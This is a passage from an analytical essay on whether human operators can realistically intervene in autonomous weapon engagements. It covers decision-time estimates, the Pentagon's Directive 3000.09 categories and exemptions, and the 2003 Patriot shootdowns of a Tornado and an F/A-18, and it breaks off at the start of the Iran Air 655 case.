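These results are closer to an upper limit than to a typical value, because they assume that the radar detects the missile as soon as it clears the horizon. If waves or bad weather hide the faster missile until it is 20 km away, the decision time falls from ten seconds to about one. Doubling the height of the radar to 40 metres would add about eight seconds. A ship's designers can therefore give the crew a little more time to decide, but an attacker can cancel this gain by building a faster missile.

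The calculation also allows for only one shot. To leave time for a second interceptor if the first misses, a crew has to launch the first one earlier. Against the slower missile, they would have to launch about seven seconds earlier, and they have enough time to do so. Against the faster one, the first launch would have to come about eight and a half seconds after detection, when the equipment is still tracking and reacting, so the ship gets only one shot even if nobody spends any time deciding. The commander then has a strong reason not to deliberate for ten seconds, since any further delay could mean losing that shot too.

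### From rocket-propelled grenades to loitering munitions

Some defensive systems leave even less time. Goalkeeper, a Dutch ship-defence gun with the same job as Phalanx, is usually quoted as taking 5.5 seconds from detecting a missile flying at twice the speed of sound to destroying it, during which the missile covers less than 4 km. The 5.5 seconds include the firing, so an operator who first had to understand the scene would still be doing so when the engagement ended.

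The formula gives a rough estimate for other kinds of engagement. The inputs below are assumed round numbers, not specifications of any real system.

| Engagement | Assumptions | Decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicle's protection system against a rocket-propelled grenade | Grenade at 200 m/s, fired from 200 m | None (it arrives in 1 s) |
| Counter-rocket gun | Rocket at 300 m/s, detected at 5 km; shells at 800 m/s meet it at 1 km; 5 s for tracking and reaction | About 7 s |
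| Long-range missile battery against a ballistic missile | Target at 1,500 m/s, detected at 100 km; equally fast interceptor meets it at 20 km; 10 s for tracking and reaction | About 30 s |
| Gun against a propeller-driven attack drone | Drone at 50 m/s, detected at 5 km; shells at 800 m/s meet it at 1 km; 10 s for tracking and reaction | About 70 s |
| Long-range missile battery against an aircraft | Target at 250 m/s, detected at 100 km; interceptor at 1,000 m/s meets it at 40 km; 10 s for tracking and reaction | About 190 s |

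In this table, an operator has much more time against a single drone than against a single rocket, but drones are cheap enough to send in groups. If ten arrive together, one operator has about seven seconds for each, as little as for a single rocket. The operator also has much less time if the radar detects a small drone only at 1 or 2 km.

The two rows for a long-range battery, the class that includes Patriot, show a problem that has no counterpart in driving. With the same equipment, the same crew has half a minute for a ballistic missile and about three minutes for an aircraft, and it learns from the system's classification which of the two it is facing. If the software misclassifies an aircraft as a ballistic missile, which is the error the crew most needs to catch, the crew will work to the half-minute deadline even though it has time to make enquiries.

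Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that most existing weapons able to select and engage targets by themselves are supervised defences meant to fire autonomously only when people have no time to respond. By the figures above, that condition fits vehicle protection systems, close-in guns and counter-rocket guns quite well, but it fits a long-range battery only against some of its targets.

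Loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive onto a target, are at the slow end. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that they were the only offensive weapons known to find and attack targets on their own. People decide beforehand where and how long the munition may circle and what category of target it may attack.

If such a munition has a working data link and needs an operator's approval to attack, the formula hardly applies, because nothing is flying towards the operator. If the munition has 20 minutes of fuel left, the operator can watch a suspected military lorry for most of that time. Waiting may let the lorry escape, but it does not put the operator's own ship or base at immediate risk. Once the munition dives, the operator has much less time. A dive from 2 km at 70 m/s lasts just under 30 seconds, and the operator can use that time only if the munition accepts a late order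 to break off. If the enemy jams the link, the operator cannot intervene, however slowly the munition flies.

Engagements with a robotic sentry gun can also be slow. A person approaching on foot at 1.5 m/s takes more than five minutes to cover 500 metres, long enough for a guard to look through a camera, call out a warning and ask a superior. If the person opens fire from a distance, the guard loses that time.

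### Which engagements leave room for a takeover

A takeover is not realistic when an engagement leaves the operator less than about ten seconds. The driving experiments suggest that people need most of that time to grasp the layout of a scene they have not been following, and the operator would still have to identify the object. This rules out takeover for vehicle protection systems, close-in guns, most counter-rocket fire and the defence of a ship against a single very fast missile. Attacks by several slower missiles or drones can leave just as little time.

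When the operator has between roughly ten seconds and half a minute, much depends on what they were doing beforehand. An operator who has followed the track since it appeared is closer to Gold and colleagues' manual drivers, and may be able to stop a launch. One who has to be alerted first can probably do little more than confirm the system's choice. An operator who has a minute or more for one target, or who controls a loitering munition over a working link, has enough time in principle for a real takeover.

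These boundaries are rough, because a missile crew cannot be expected to behave exactly like motorists in a simulator. They are probably generous to the weapon operator, because the operator and the driver have different evidence available when they take over. The driver can see the closed lane and the lorry alongside through the windscreen, whether or not the car's software has recognised them, and so has evidence that does not come from the automation.

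An air-defence operator usually has no such view. The aircraft may be 50 km away or behind cloud, and the operator taking over sees a symbol on a display, with a track and a label that the system may have got wrong. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that automatic target recognition deteriorates rapidly in bad weather and cluttered surroundings, so the label may be least reliable when the operator is least able to see the object directly.

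A driver can use extra seconds to look at more of the road, but an operator who looks longer at the same symbol may notice an odd change of course or height and otherwise learns little. The operator needs a separate source, such as another radar, a camera, a flight schedule or a radio call to the aircraft, and each takes time to consult. If a radio call and its answer take 40 seconds, an operator with a minute can check one aircraft this way, while one with 30 seconds has to decide without an answer.

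## The categories used for weapons and what they say about fallback

The driving levels specify who drives the car, who watches the road, who acts when the automation fails, and in what conditions these roles apply. A missile crew needs the same things specified before an attack begins, because an operator with thirty seconds to judge a target has no time to work out who is supposed to stop the launch. The categories that governments, campaigners and academics use for weapons deal mainly with who picks the target. Most of them rely on an operator to step in when the system fails, but don't cover whether the operator could keep up with it.

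### The Pentagon's three classes

The US Department of Defense issued a policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office that later rewrote the policy, calls it the world's first on such weapons. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is usually called Directive 3000.09 and divides weapon systems into three classes.

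A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". The weapon may, on its own, find, track and point out potential targets, rank the chosen ones, time the shot and steer itself to impact, provided the operator decides what to attack. The class includes "fire and forget" missiles whose seekers lock on to a target only after launch. With these missiles, the crew relies on tactics to make it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches on.

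An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 text had "a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time. Removing "human" does not change the definition's meaning, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are autonomous weapons designed to let operators "intervene and terminate engagements", including after a failure, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is the only class whose definition mentions failure, which makes it the Pentagon definition closest to J3016's concept of fallback.

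The standard is loose, though. The department sets no minimum time for the operator to act, and by writing "unacceptable" it concedes that some damage may occur before the operator intervenes. Suppose a ship's gun in automatic mode shoots down a friendly helicopter, and the operator stops it before it turns to a second one. Whether the operator intervened in time depends on whether losing one helicopter counts as acceptable.

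The department, by contrast, defines failure broadly, to include malfunctions, coding errors, human error, poor interaction between crew and machine, jamming, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations. The definition therefore seems to include the case that is hard for a fallback to handle, in which every component works and the system still mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile. The department adds that minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

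The Pentagon's directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. Landmines, the standard example of a weapon with nobody in the loop, therefore have no class in its scheme.

### Human Rights Watch's loops and Sharkey's levels

In the same week of November 2012, Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, published *Losing Humanity* with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The report sorted robotic weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. A weapon with a human in the loop may select targets by itself but uses force only on a human command.

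Human Rights Watch also counted on-the-loop weapons as "fully autonomous" if their supervision is so limited that they are in effect out of the loop. Under this definition, the category depends on whether the supervisor can really supervise, which the Pentagon's definitions do not consider. Human Rights Watch set no numerical threshold, but a close-in gun such as Goalkeeper would be a strong candidate for the "fully autonomous" category.

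The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) treats these loop terms as other names for the Pentagon's classes: semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, supervised ones have a human on the loop, and fully autonomous ones have a human out of the loop. The terms fit the classes well for most weapons but poorly for a fire-and-forget missile. It is semi-autonomous because a person chose its target, but after launch it continues on its own and nobody can intervene. The human is then out of the loop by the test that Scharre and Horowitz proposed in 2015.

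Noel Sharkey's five-level scale in *Staying in the Loop* (2016) divides the human's role more finely. At level 1 the human deliberates about a target, at level 2 chooses from a list, at level 3 gives approval, at level 4 has a limited time to veto, and at level 5 has no role.

Sharkey considers only level 1 clearly acceptable and accepts level 2 if people actually deliberate over the list. At level 3 the danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. At level 4 the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, which Sharkey argues undermines the legal presumption that a target is civilian when there is doubt.

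The scale is useful for fallback because Sharkey attaches conditions to level 1. The person must understand the situation at the moment of attack, notice what has changed since the planning, have enough time to think, and have a quick way to suspend or abort the attack. These conditions describe a state the person must be in, much as J3016 requires a fallback-ready user to be receptive to a request, but they are far more demanding. Most of the air-defence engagements with decision times estimated in the previous section would not give the person enough time to think.

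### Copying the driving levels to weapons

The driving levels can be applied to weapons by replacing "driving" with "engaging". At Level 2, the weapon would track, select and fire while an operator watched constantly and, if necessary, stopped it without being prompted. At Level 3, the weapon would monitor its own performance, and the operator could do something else until the weapon issued a request to intervene. At Level 4, the weapon would handle its own failures by entering a safe state.

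The Pentagon's definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires an operator who can intervene, but it does not specify whether that person must watch the display or may wait for an alarm. In cars, this distinction separates Level 2 from Level 3. Two air-defence crews would be operating weapons of the same class even if one followed every track and the other did something else until an alarm sounded.

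Level 3 has serious problems when copied to weapons. A system that has mistaken an airliner for a bomber will not issue a request to intervene, and in a fast engagement any request comes too late. Level 3 is therefore useful only in a narrow range of cases, such as when the equipment can detect a fault during a slow engagement. For example, a loitering munition that can no longer match its camera picture to its assigned target could circle and request intervention.

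Level 4 is difficult to apply to weapons because stopping may not put them in a safe state. A car is usually safe once it has stopped, but if a ship's gun stops firing at an incoming missile, the missile gets through.

### Four questions for every category

The table compares the schemes on the four questions. The driving rows adapt J3016's wording to weapons and leave out Levels 0, 1 and 5.

| Category | Who identifies and fires | Who watches | Who acts on failure | Within what limits |
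|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon: semi-autonomous | Operator chooses the target; weapon may find it, time the shot and home in | Not stated | Not stated | The chosen target or group |
| Pentagon: operator-supervised | Weapon | Operator, by implication | Operator, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" | Time, area and other constraints that match the commander's intentions |
| Pentagon: autonomous, unsupervised | Weapon | Nobody | No person named | As for operator-supervised |
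| Human Rights Watch: in the loop | Weapon selects; human orders the shot | Human, by implication | Human, by withholding the order | Not stated |
| Human Rights Watch: on the loop | Weapon | Human | Human, by overriding | Not stated |
| Human Rights Watch: out of the loop | Weapon | Nobody | Nobody | Not stated |
| Sharkey 1 | Human | Human | Human, by aborting | One attack that the human has thought through |
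| Sharkey 2 | Program lists; human chooses | Human | Human, by rejecting the list | Not stated |
| Sharkey 3 | Program selects; human approves | Human | Human, by refusing | Not stated |
| Sharkey 4 | Program, unless a human objects | Human | Human, by vetoing in time | A deadline for the human, none for the weapon |
| Sharkey 5 | Program | Nobody | Nobody | Not stated |
| Driving Level 2, copied | Weapon | Operator | Operator, unprompted | The conditions it was designed for |
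| Driving Level 3, copied | Weapon | Weapon | Operator, on request | The conditions it was designed for |
| Driving Level 4, copied | Weapon | Weapon | Weapon, by reaching a safe state | The conditions it was designed for |

The Pentagon's time and area constraints also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon of any class that cannot stay within them must end the engagement or request further input from the operator.

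The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does not make anyone responsible for noticing if a target is no longer appropriate after the operator has chosen it. This is the most surprising gap, because people worry least about this class of weapon. It hardly matters for a missile that arrives twenty seconds later, but if a munition flies for half an hour to a lorry's last known position, a bus could be parked there by the time it arrives.

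Where the failure column names a person, that person's ability to respond is mostly assumed. None of the definitions limits how many targets one person may supervise, although several fast missiles arriving together can leave only two or three seconds for each. The Department of Defense requires a display that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must also certify that they have trained their operators to exercise judgement. These requirements are sensible, but they do not give the operator more time to deal with each missile.

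The Human Rights Watch and Sharkey scales describe the human's role but include nothing like J3016's operational design domain, so the limits column is nearly empty for both. A gun that may fire only at objects flying faster than any airliner is much less dangerous to civilians than one without that restriction, even if both have the same operator with the same veto.

### Which weapons need senior approval

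A weapon's class also determines how much scrutiny it gets before use. Under the directive, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. It needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes must go through the same process.

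At the first approval, the officials verify that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that there is a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second, they verify that the service has demonstrated the displays, training and tactics, tested the weapon in realistic conditions, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. If the algorithms, the intended targets or the operating environment change substantially, the approval process starts again.

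Accounts differ on how demanding this process is. Horowitz describes it as a simple checklist of rules that every weapon should meet anyway. Before the 2023 rewrite, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, called it "incredibly rigorous".

The Department of Defense exempts many weapons from senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode and autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as jammers. The exemption that matters most for fallback covers operator-supervised weapons used for local defence. These may select and engage equipment, but not people, to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on staffed bases or on vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard. A saturation attack has more incoming weapons than the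 defenders can easily handle at once.

This exemption appears to assume human supervision in the situations where that supervision is weakest. A weapon qualifies only if an operator can intervene, and only for use against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for an operator to do much about. The same weapon might have to go through the senior review if it were meant for slower attacks, where an operator could investigate each target.

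The directive does not explain the exemption, but Horowitz does. Autonomous defences for bases and ships have existed for decades, and Horowitz thinks the ordinary review processes are enough to ensure their safety. The Phalanx gun has been on US Navy ships since 1980 and recently defended them against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. A person normally controls it directly and switches it to automatic when there are too many threats for a human to track. For Horowitz, the human judgement lies in the decision to switch and in the commander's earlier authorisation to use the gun. On this account, the operator's chance to stop the gun once it is firing matters much less.

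The argument is fairly good for Phalanx. Its range is short, it attacks objects rather than people, and the ship's crew may die if it doesn't fire. Even Sharkey, a critic, makes an exception for automatic weapons that intercept missiles and shells from a fixed base, in predictable surroundings with little risk to civilians. That exception also requires constant human vigilance and a rapid way to shut the weapon down, so it too relies on a fast operator.

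But the exemption covers more than Phalanx. The directive does not define "local", and the weapon does not have to be at the base it protects, because networked defence also counts. A long-range missile battery covering an airfield could plausibly qualify because ballistic missiles leave its operators so little time. Yet its worst mistake would be to shoot down an aircraft that they had time to check. Crewed aircraft presumably still count as equipment, so limiting the exemption to equipment targets would not exclude them.

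A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed ships. For these weapons, the department does not require the attack to be time-critical. The case for speed is also weaker, because there is no one aboard whose life would be at risk if the operators took another minute.

These weapons still need legal review and realistic testing, and the service that wants one must document why it is exempt. But they are exempt from a check by officials outside that service on whether displays, training and tactics let an operator exercise judgement. That seems the wrong check to drop for a weapon whose exemption depends on its operator. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for any autonomous weapon in cases of "urgent military need".

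Human Rights Watch (2023) called the reissued directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of such weapons. The organization acknowledged that the department was serious about having a process, but judged that the new text did not radically change the old one.

### Human judgement and the human in the loop

US policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. Horowitz points out that the directive's drafters deliberately left those words out. The directive also does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects news reports that claim otherwise.

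The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It gives "appropriate" no fixed meaning. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) cites a 2016 statement to the United Nations in which the US defended the vagueness on the grounds that the right level depends on the setting.

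Horowitz illustrates the requirement with an imagined air-to-air missile for use where the enemy jams communications. A commander authorises force and a pilot launches the missile, which then switches on its seeker, uses image-recognition software to find a target and attacks it. Nobody can overrule the missile after launch. Horowitz counts both the commander's authorisation and the pilot's decision to launch as human judgement.

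That may be a good account of who is responsible, but it leaves no human fallback if the software picks out the wrong aircraft, because the commander and the pilot have both finished their part by then. Horowitz would reply that this is already true of existing radar-guided missiles, which also search for their target after launch, and that the new seeker is simply smarter. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a smarter seeker is attractive partly because crews can send it into areas they know less about, where they have less information on which to base their judgement before launch.

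Officials repeat the mistaken belief themselves. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who said in June 2026 that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The official may have meant that a person always authorises the mission. Horowitz finds this mix-up common: people use one phrase for the commander who approves an operation and for the operator who approves a shot. Horowitz would drop the loop language for autonomous weapons and speak of human responsibility instead. (For nuclear weapons the United States did commit itself in 2022 to a human "in the loop" for decisions on their use.)

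The confusion matters for fallback because the directive permits weapons that fire even if their operator does not respond, while a reader who hears "in the loop" will assume that a weapon holds fire in that case.

### One drone, more than one class

The same hardware can belong to different classes. Just Security cites the Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the US company Anduril. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate as a swarm under a single operator. Anduril has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop", which would make them operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack, so crews reportedly use the drones as semi-autonomous weapons even though they could be autonomous.

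The Pentagon's wording helps produce this result. The department defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select and engage targets by itself, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one *intended* to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone like the Altius arguably meets both definitions. The exemption from senior review also depends on intention, because it covers semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously.

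A drone's class determines what happens when its radio link fails. A drone that needs approval cannot attack without the link, but if the operator only has a veto, losing the link removes the veto and the attack may go ahead. Enemy jamming could therefore turn a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one mid-mission, unless its designers or commanders had planned for this. Commanders may not make such a change on their own, because the Department of Defense requires them to use each weapon in line with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. An outsider who examined the drone could not tell which rule its crew was following.

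Outsiders have had trouble establishing how autonomously the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, operated in Libya. A 2021 United Nations report described its use against retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

The term "specific target group" is also open to interpretation. It matters because a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous when its operator selects such a group rather than each target in it. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for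 individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

According to the article, the directive is unclear on how tightly bound a group must be. The glossary partly answers this by defining a specific target group as a discrete group, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks", and excluding a general class or a particular model of tank. So a swarm that attacks any tank of the right model within a given area is selecting its own targets, and needs approval as an autonomous weapon.

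The scattered formation is still a problem. A tank driving at an assumed 30 km/h can be anywhere within 10 km of its old position after 20 minutes, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. Other tanks, perhaps including friendly ones, may be in that area too. A drone that had followed one tank continuously could reasonably treat it as part of the chosen group. A drone that arrives later and recognises only the tank's model cannot tell whether it belonged to the formation, so the drone is attacking a type of target rather than the chosen group. The commander would have approved a semi-autonomous attack at launch that became autonomous on the way, without anybody changing a setting.

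### The dispute with Anthropic and the overdue update

The definitions drew wider attention in February 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to permit the use of their models for "all lawful purposes", and was concerned that Anthropic might try to restrict military uses it disapproved of. Anthropic was willing to adapt its terms but refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might be critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic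 sued, won a preliminary ruling in a district court in March and lost one in an appeals court in April. As of April, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon was not publicly known to use Anthropic's Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It orders the Pentagon to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system on which US forces depend. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) presents it as a response to the dispute. The memorandum also gave the defense secretary until 3 September to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, which the department must then review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

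No new version appears to have been published by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is still the one to go by. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, so Congress may learn of one before the public does. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. An internal memo sets October 2027 as the target for the command's first operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

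The memorandum gives some idea of what the update should contain. The White House wants military AI to be controllable, and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This is close to a definition of fallback, but it doesn't specify who takes the action or how quickly.

Members of Congress have tried to be more specific. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill in June that would write the directive's review process into law. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, have a fail-safe for manual control and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses. The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, according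 to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, and so to software that proposes targets long before any weapon is launched.

The Senate draft would fill some of the blanks in the table, mainly by requiring a means of intervention for weapons that now need none. Manual control works poorly as a fallback in the fastest engagements, because a crew that switched to it in the last ten seconds would probably lose the ship. The records and near-miss data may be more useful, since they would show how often operators who had the means to intervene did so in time.

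## Mistaken shootdowns and what their crews could do

Armed forces rarely publish records of an engagement unless it has gone badly wrong and an inquiry follows. The most detailed inquiries concern aircraft shot down by their own side. These inquiries describe what the crew's equipment showed, what else the crew could have checked, how much time it had and who was supposed to stop the shot.

### A British Tornado, 23 March 2003

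In the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait as it returned from a mission. Both crew members died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings.

The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Shortly before 2.48 a.m. the Tornado began its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base. The crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at the battery. The battery sent a friend-or-foe query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and it fired.

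The software had worked as designed. It recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and a few other characteristics, including the lack of a friend-or-foe reply. But the criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a jet descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

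The crew had few ways to check the label. The battery could send encrypted friend-or-foe queries, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought a better picture would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly.

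In principle, a real takeover becomes possible at about a minute, but this crew had almost no way to use that time. Its most useful option was to wait. The board judged that the system would probably then have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats, not on the threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. A crew that believes an anti-radiation missile is a minute away also has an obvious reason not to wait.

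It is unclear from the public record which mode the battery was in. The mode matters because it determines what would have happened if the crew had done nothing. The Ministry of Defence describes a crew that decided and then launched, which fits semi-automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), reviewing Patriot's performance in the war, called the operating protocol "largely automatic". Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode for this shootdown and for a second one ten days later. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later led the laboratory's assessment of both incidents.

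US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted the rules among the causes because they were not robust enough to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft.

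The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its friend-or-foe link with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of transponder failure. These are good changes that make the friend-or-foe reply more reliable, but they don't give a missile crew another way to identify an aircraft when the reply fails.

### A US Navy F/A-18, 2 April 2003

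After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted a second check before Patriot fired again. According to Hawley, they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could be fired until someone returned a launcher to ready.

In effect, this changed a veto back into an approval. But the approval now depended on a control meant for preparing equipment, and an officer might want to prepare a launcher without firing it.

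On 2 April radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. Two batteries reported an incoming missile to their command centre. The tactical director, the officer in charge of the air battle, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher engaged the track.

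The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it approaches the target. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit an F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Central Command's investigators described the order differently from Hawley. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes their finding that the command centre "had to quickly launch a countermissile" and therefore ordered the battery to launch status. In both accounts a human order released the shot, but in the investigators' account the director meant to fire at what looked like a real missile, while in Hawley's a person set off an automatic launch by mistake.

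The investigators did not explain why the batteries detected a missile. According to MIT Technology Review, Theodore Postol, a physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, suggested that batteries close together had picked up one another's radar signals. A second battery's detection would normally help confirm the first, but if interference between the batteries created the track, the second report was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

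A Patriot operator can abort an interceptor in flight, so there was one more chance to stop the engagement. An Army board later found that there had been enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. To abort in time, the director would have had to realise during the interceptor's short flight that the missile on the display did not exist. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that it had engaged an F/A-18.

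The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to request approval, so in Hawley's view the order removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, which Hawley attributes to luck. The Air Force still held the authority to approve shots when Hawley wrote in 2017.

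### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The missiles caused no damage or loss of life among coalition forces.

The board thought the trouble was partly due to the number of friendly flights. During 30 days of war, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine missiles. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen at some point.

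A simple calculation shows how much this matters to a crew. Suppose the software mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would produce about four false missiles in the war alongside the nine real ones, so roughly three out of ten missile warnings would be wrong. A crew that had been told, correctly, that the software was right about friendly aircraft 99.99 per cent of the time would still have good reason to doubt any particular warning. (The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption, as nobody has published the real rate.)

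The board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted friend-or-foe system had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air-defence systems shared much less information than planners assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's procedures, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack rather than airspace with many friendly aircraft. To address this third shortfall, the board recommended more operator involvement and control.

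### Hawley on unwarranted trust

Hawley agrees with the board that the automatic mode did not suit the war, and traces the problem to the mode's decision rules. These were adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where tracks are more ambiguous and misidentification is more likely, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units in its guidance not to use the mode.

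In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles were too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no accident, and the Army came away with what Hawley calls "unwarranted trust" in the mode. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

Hawley had warned the Army in 1992, in an unpublished first version of the paper on air defence and automation that Hawley, Mares and Giammanco published in 2005. After the shootdowns, a warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told Hawley that the old paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is therefore not a neutral witness, but the prediction was written 11 years before the accidents, and the British inquiry independently reached similar conclusions about training.

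Hawley's assessment began with an email from Major General Michael Vane, who asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The assessment criticised crews' training as well as their vigilance. They had practised rote drills until they qualified for duty, and instructors judged them by whether they followed the procedure. A crew that has only learned to follow the machine's prompts adds almost nothing as a fallback, because it will approve a false track as readily as a real one. Hawley argues that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its official mode.

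Hawley is less hopeful than the board about operator control. People are so poor at monitoring displays on which little happens that Hawley is no longer sure what adequate training for that job would be. It may be unreasonable to expect people to do it reliably. But Hawley does not want the automation removed, since a mass missile attack could overwhelm a crew that had to make every decision itself.

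The Army accepted that the system is not always right, added oversight of engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen the training substantially, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. As of 2017, crews in operational tests were still making errors like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

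### Iran Air 655, 3 July 1988

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes misread correct data and shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

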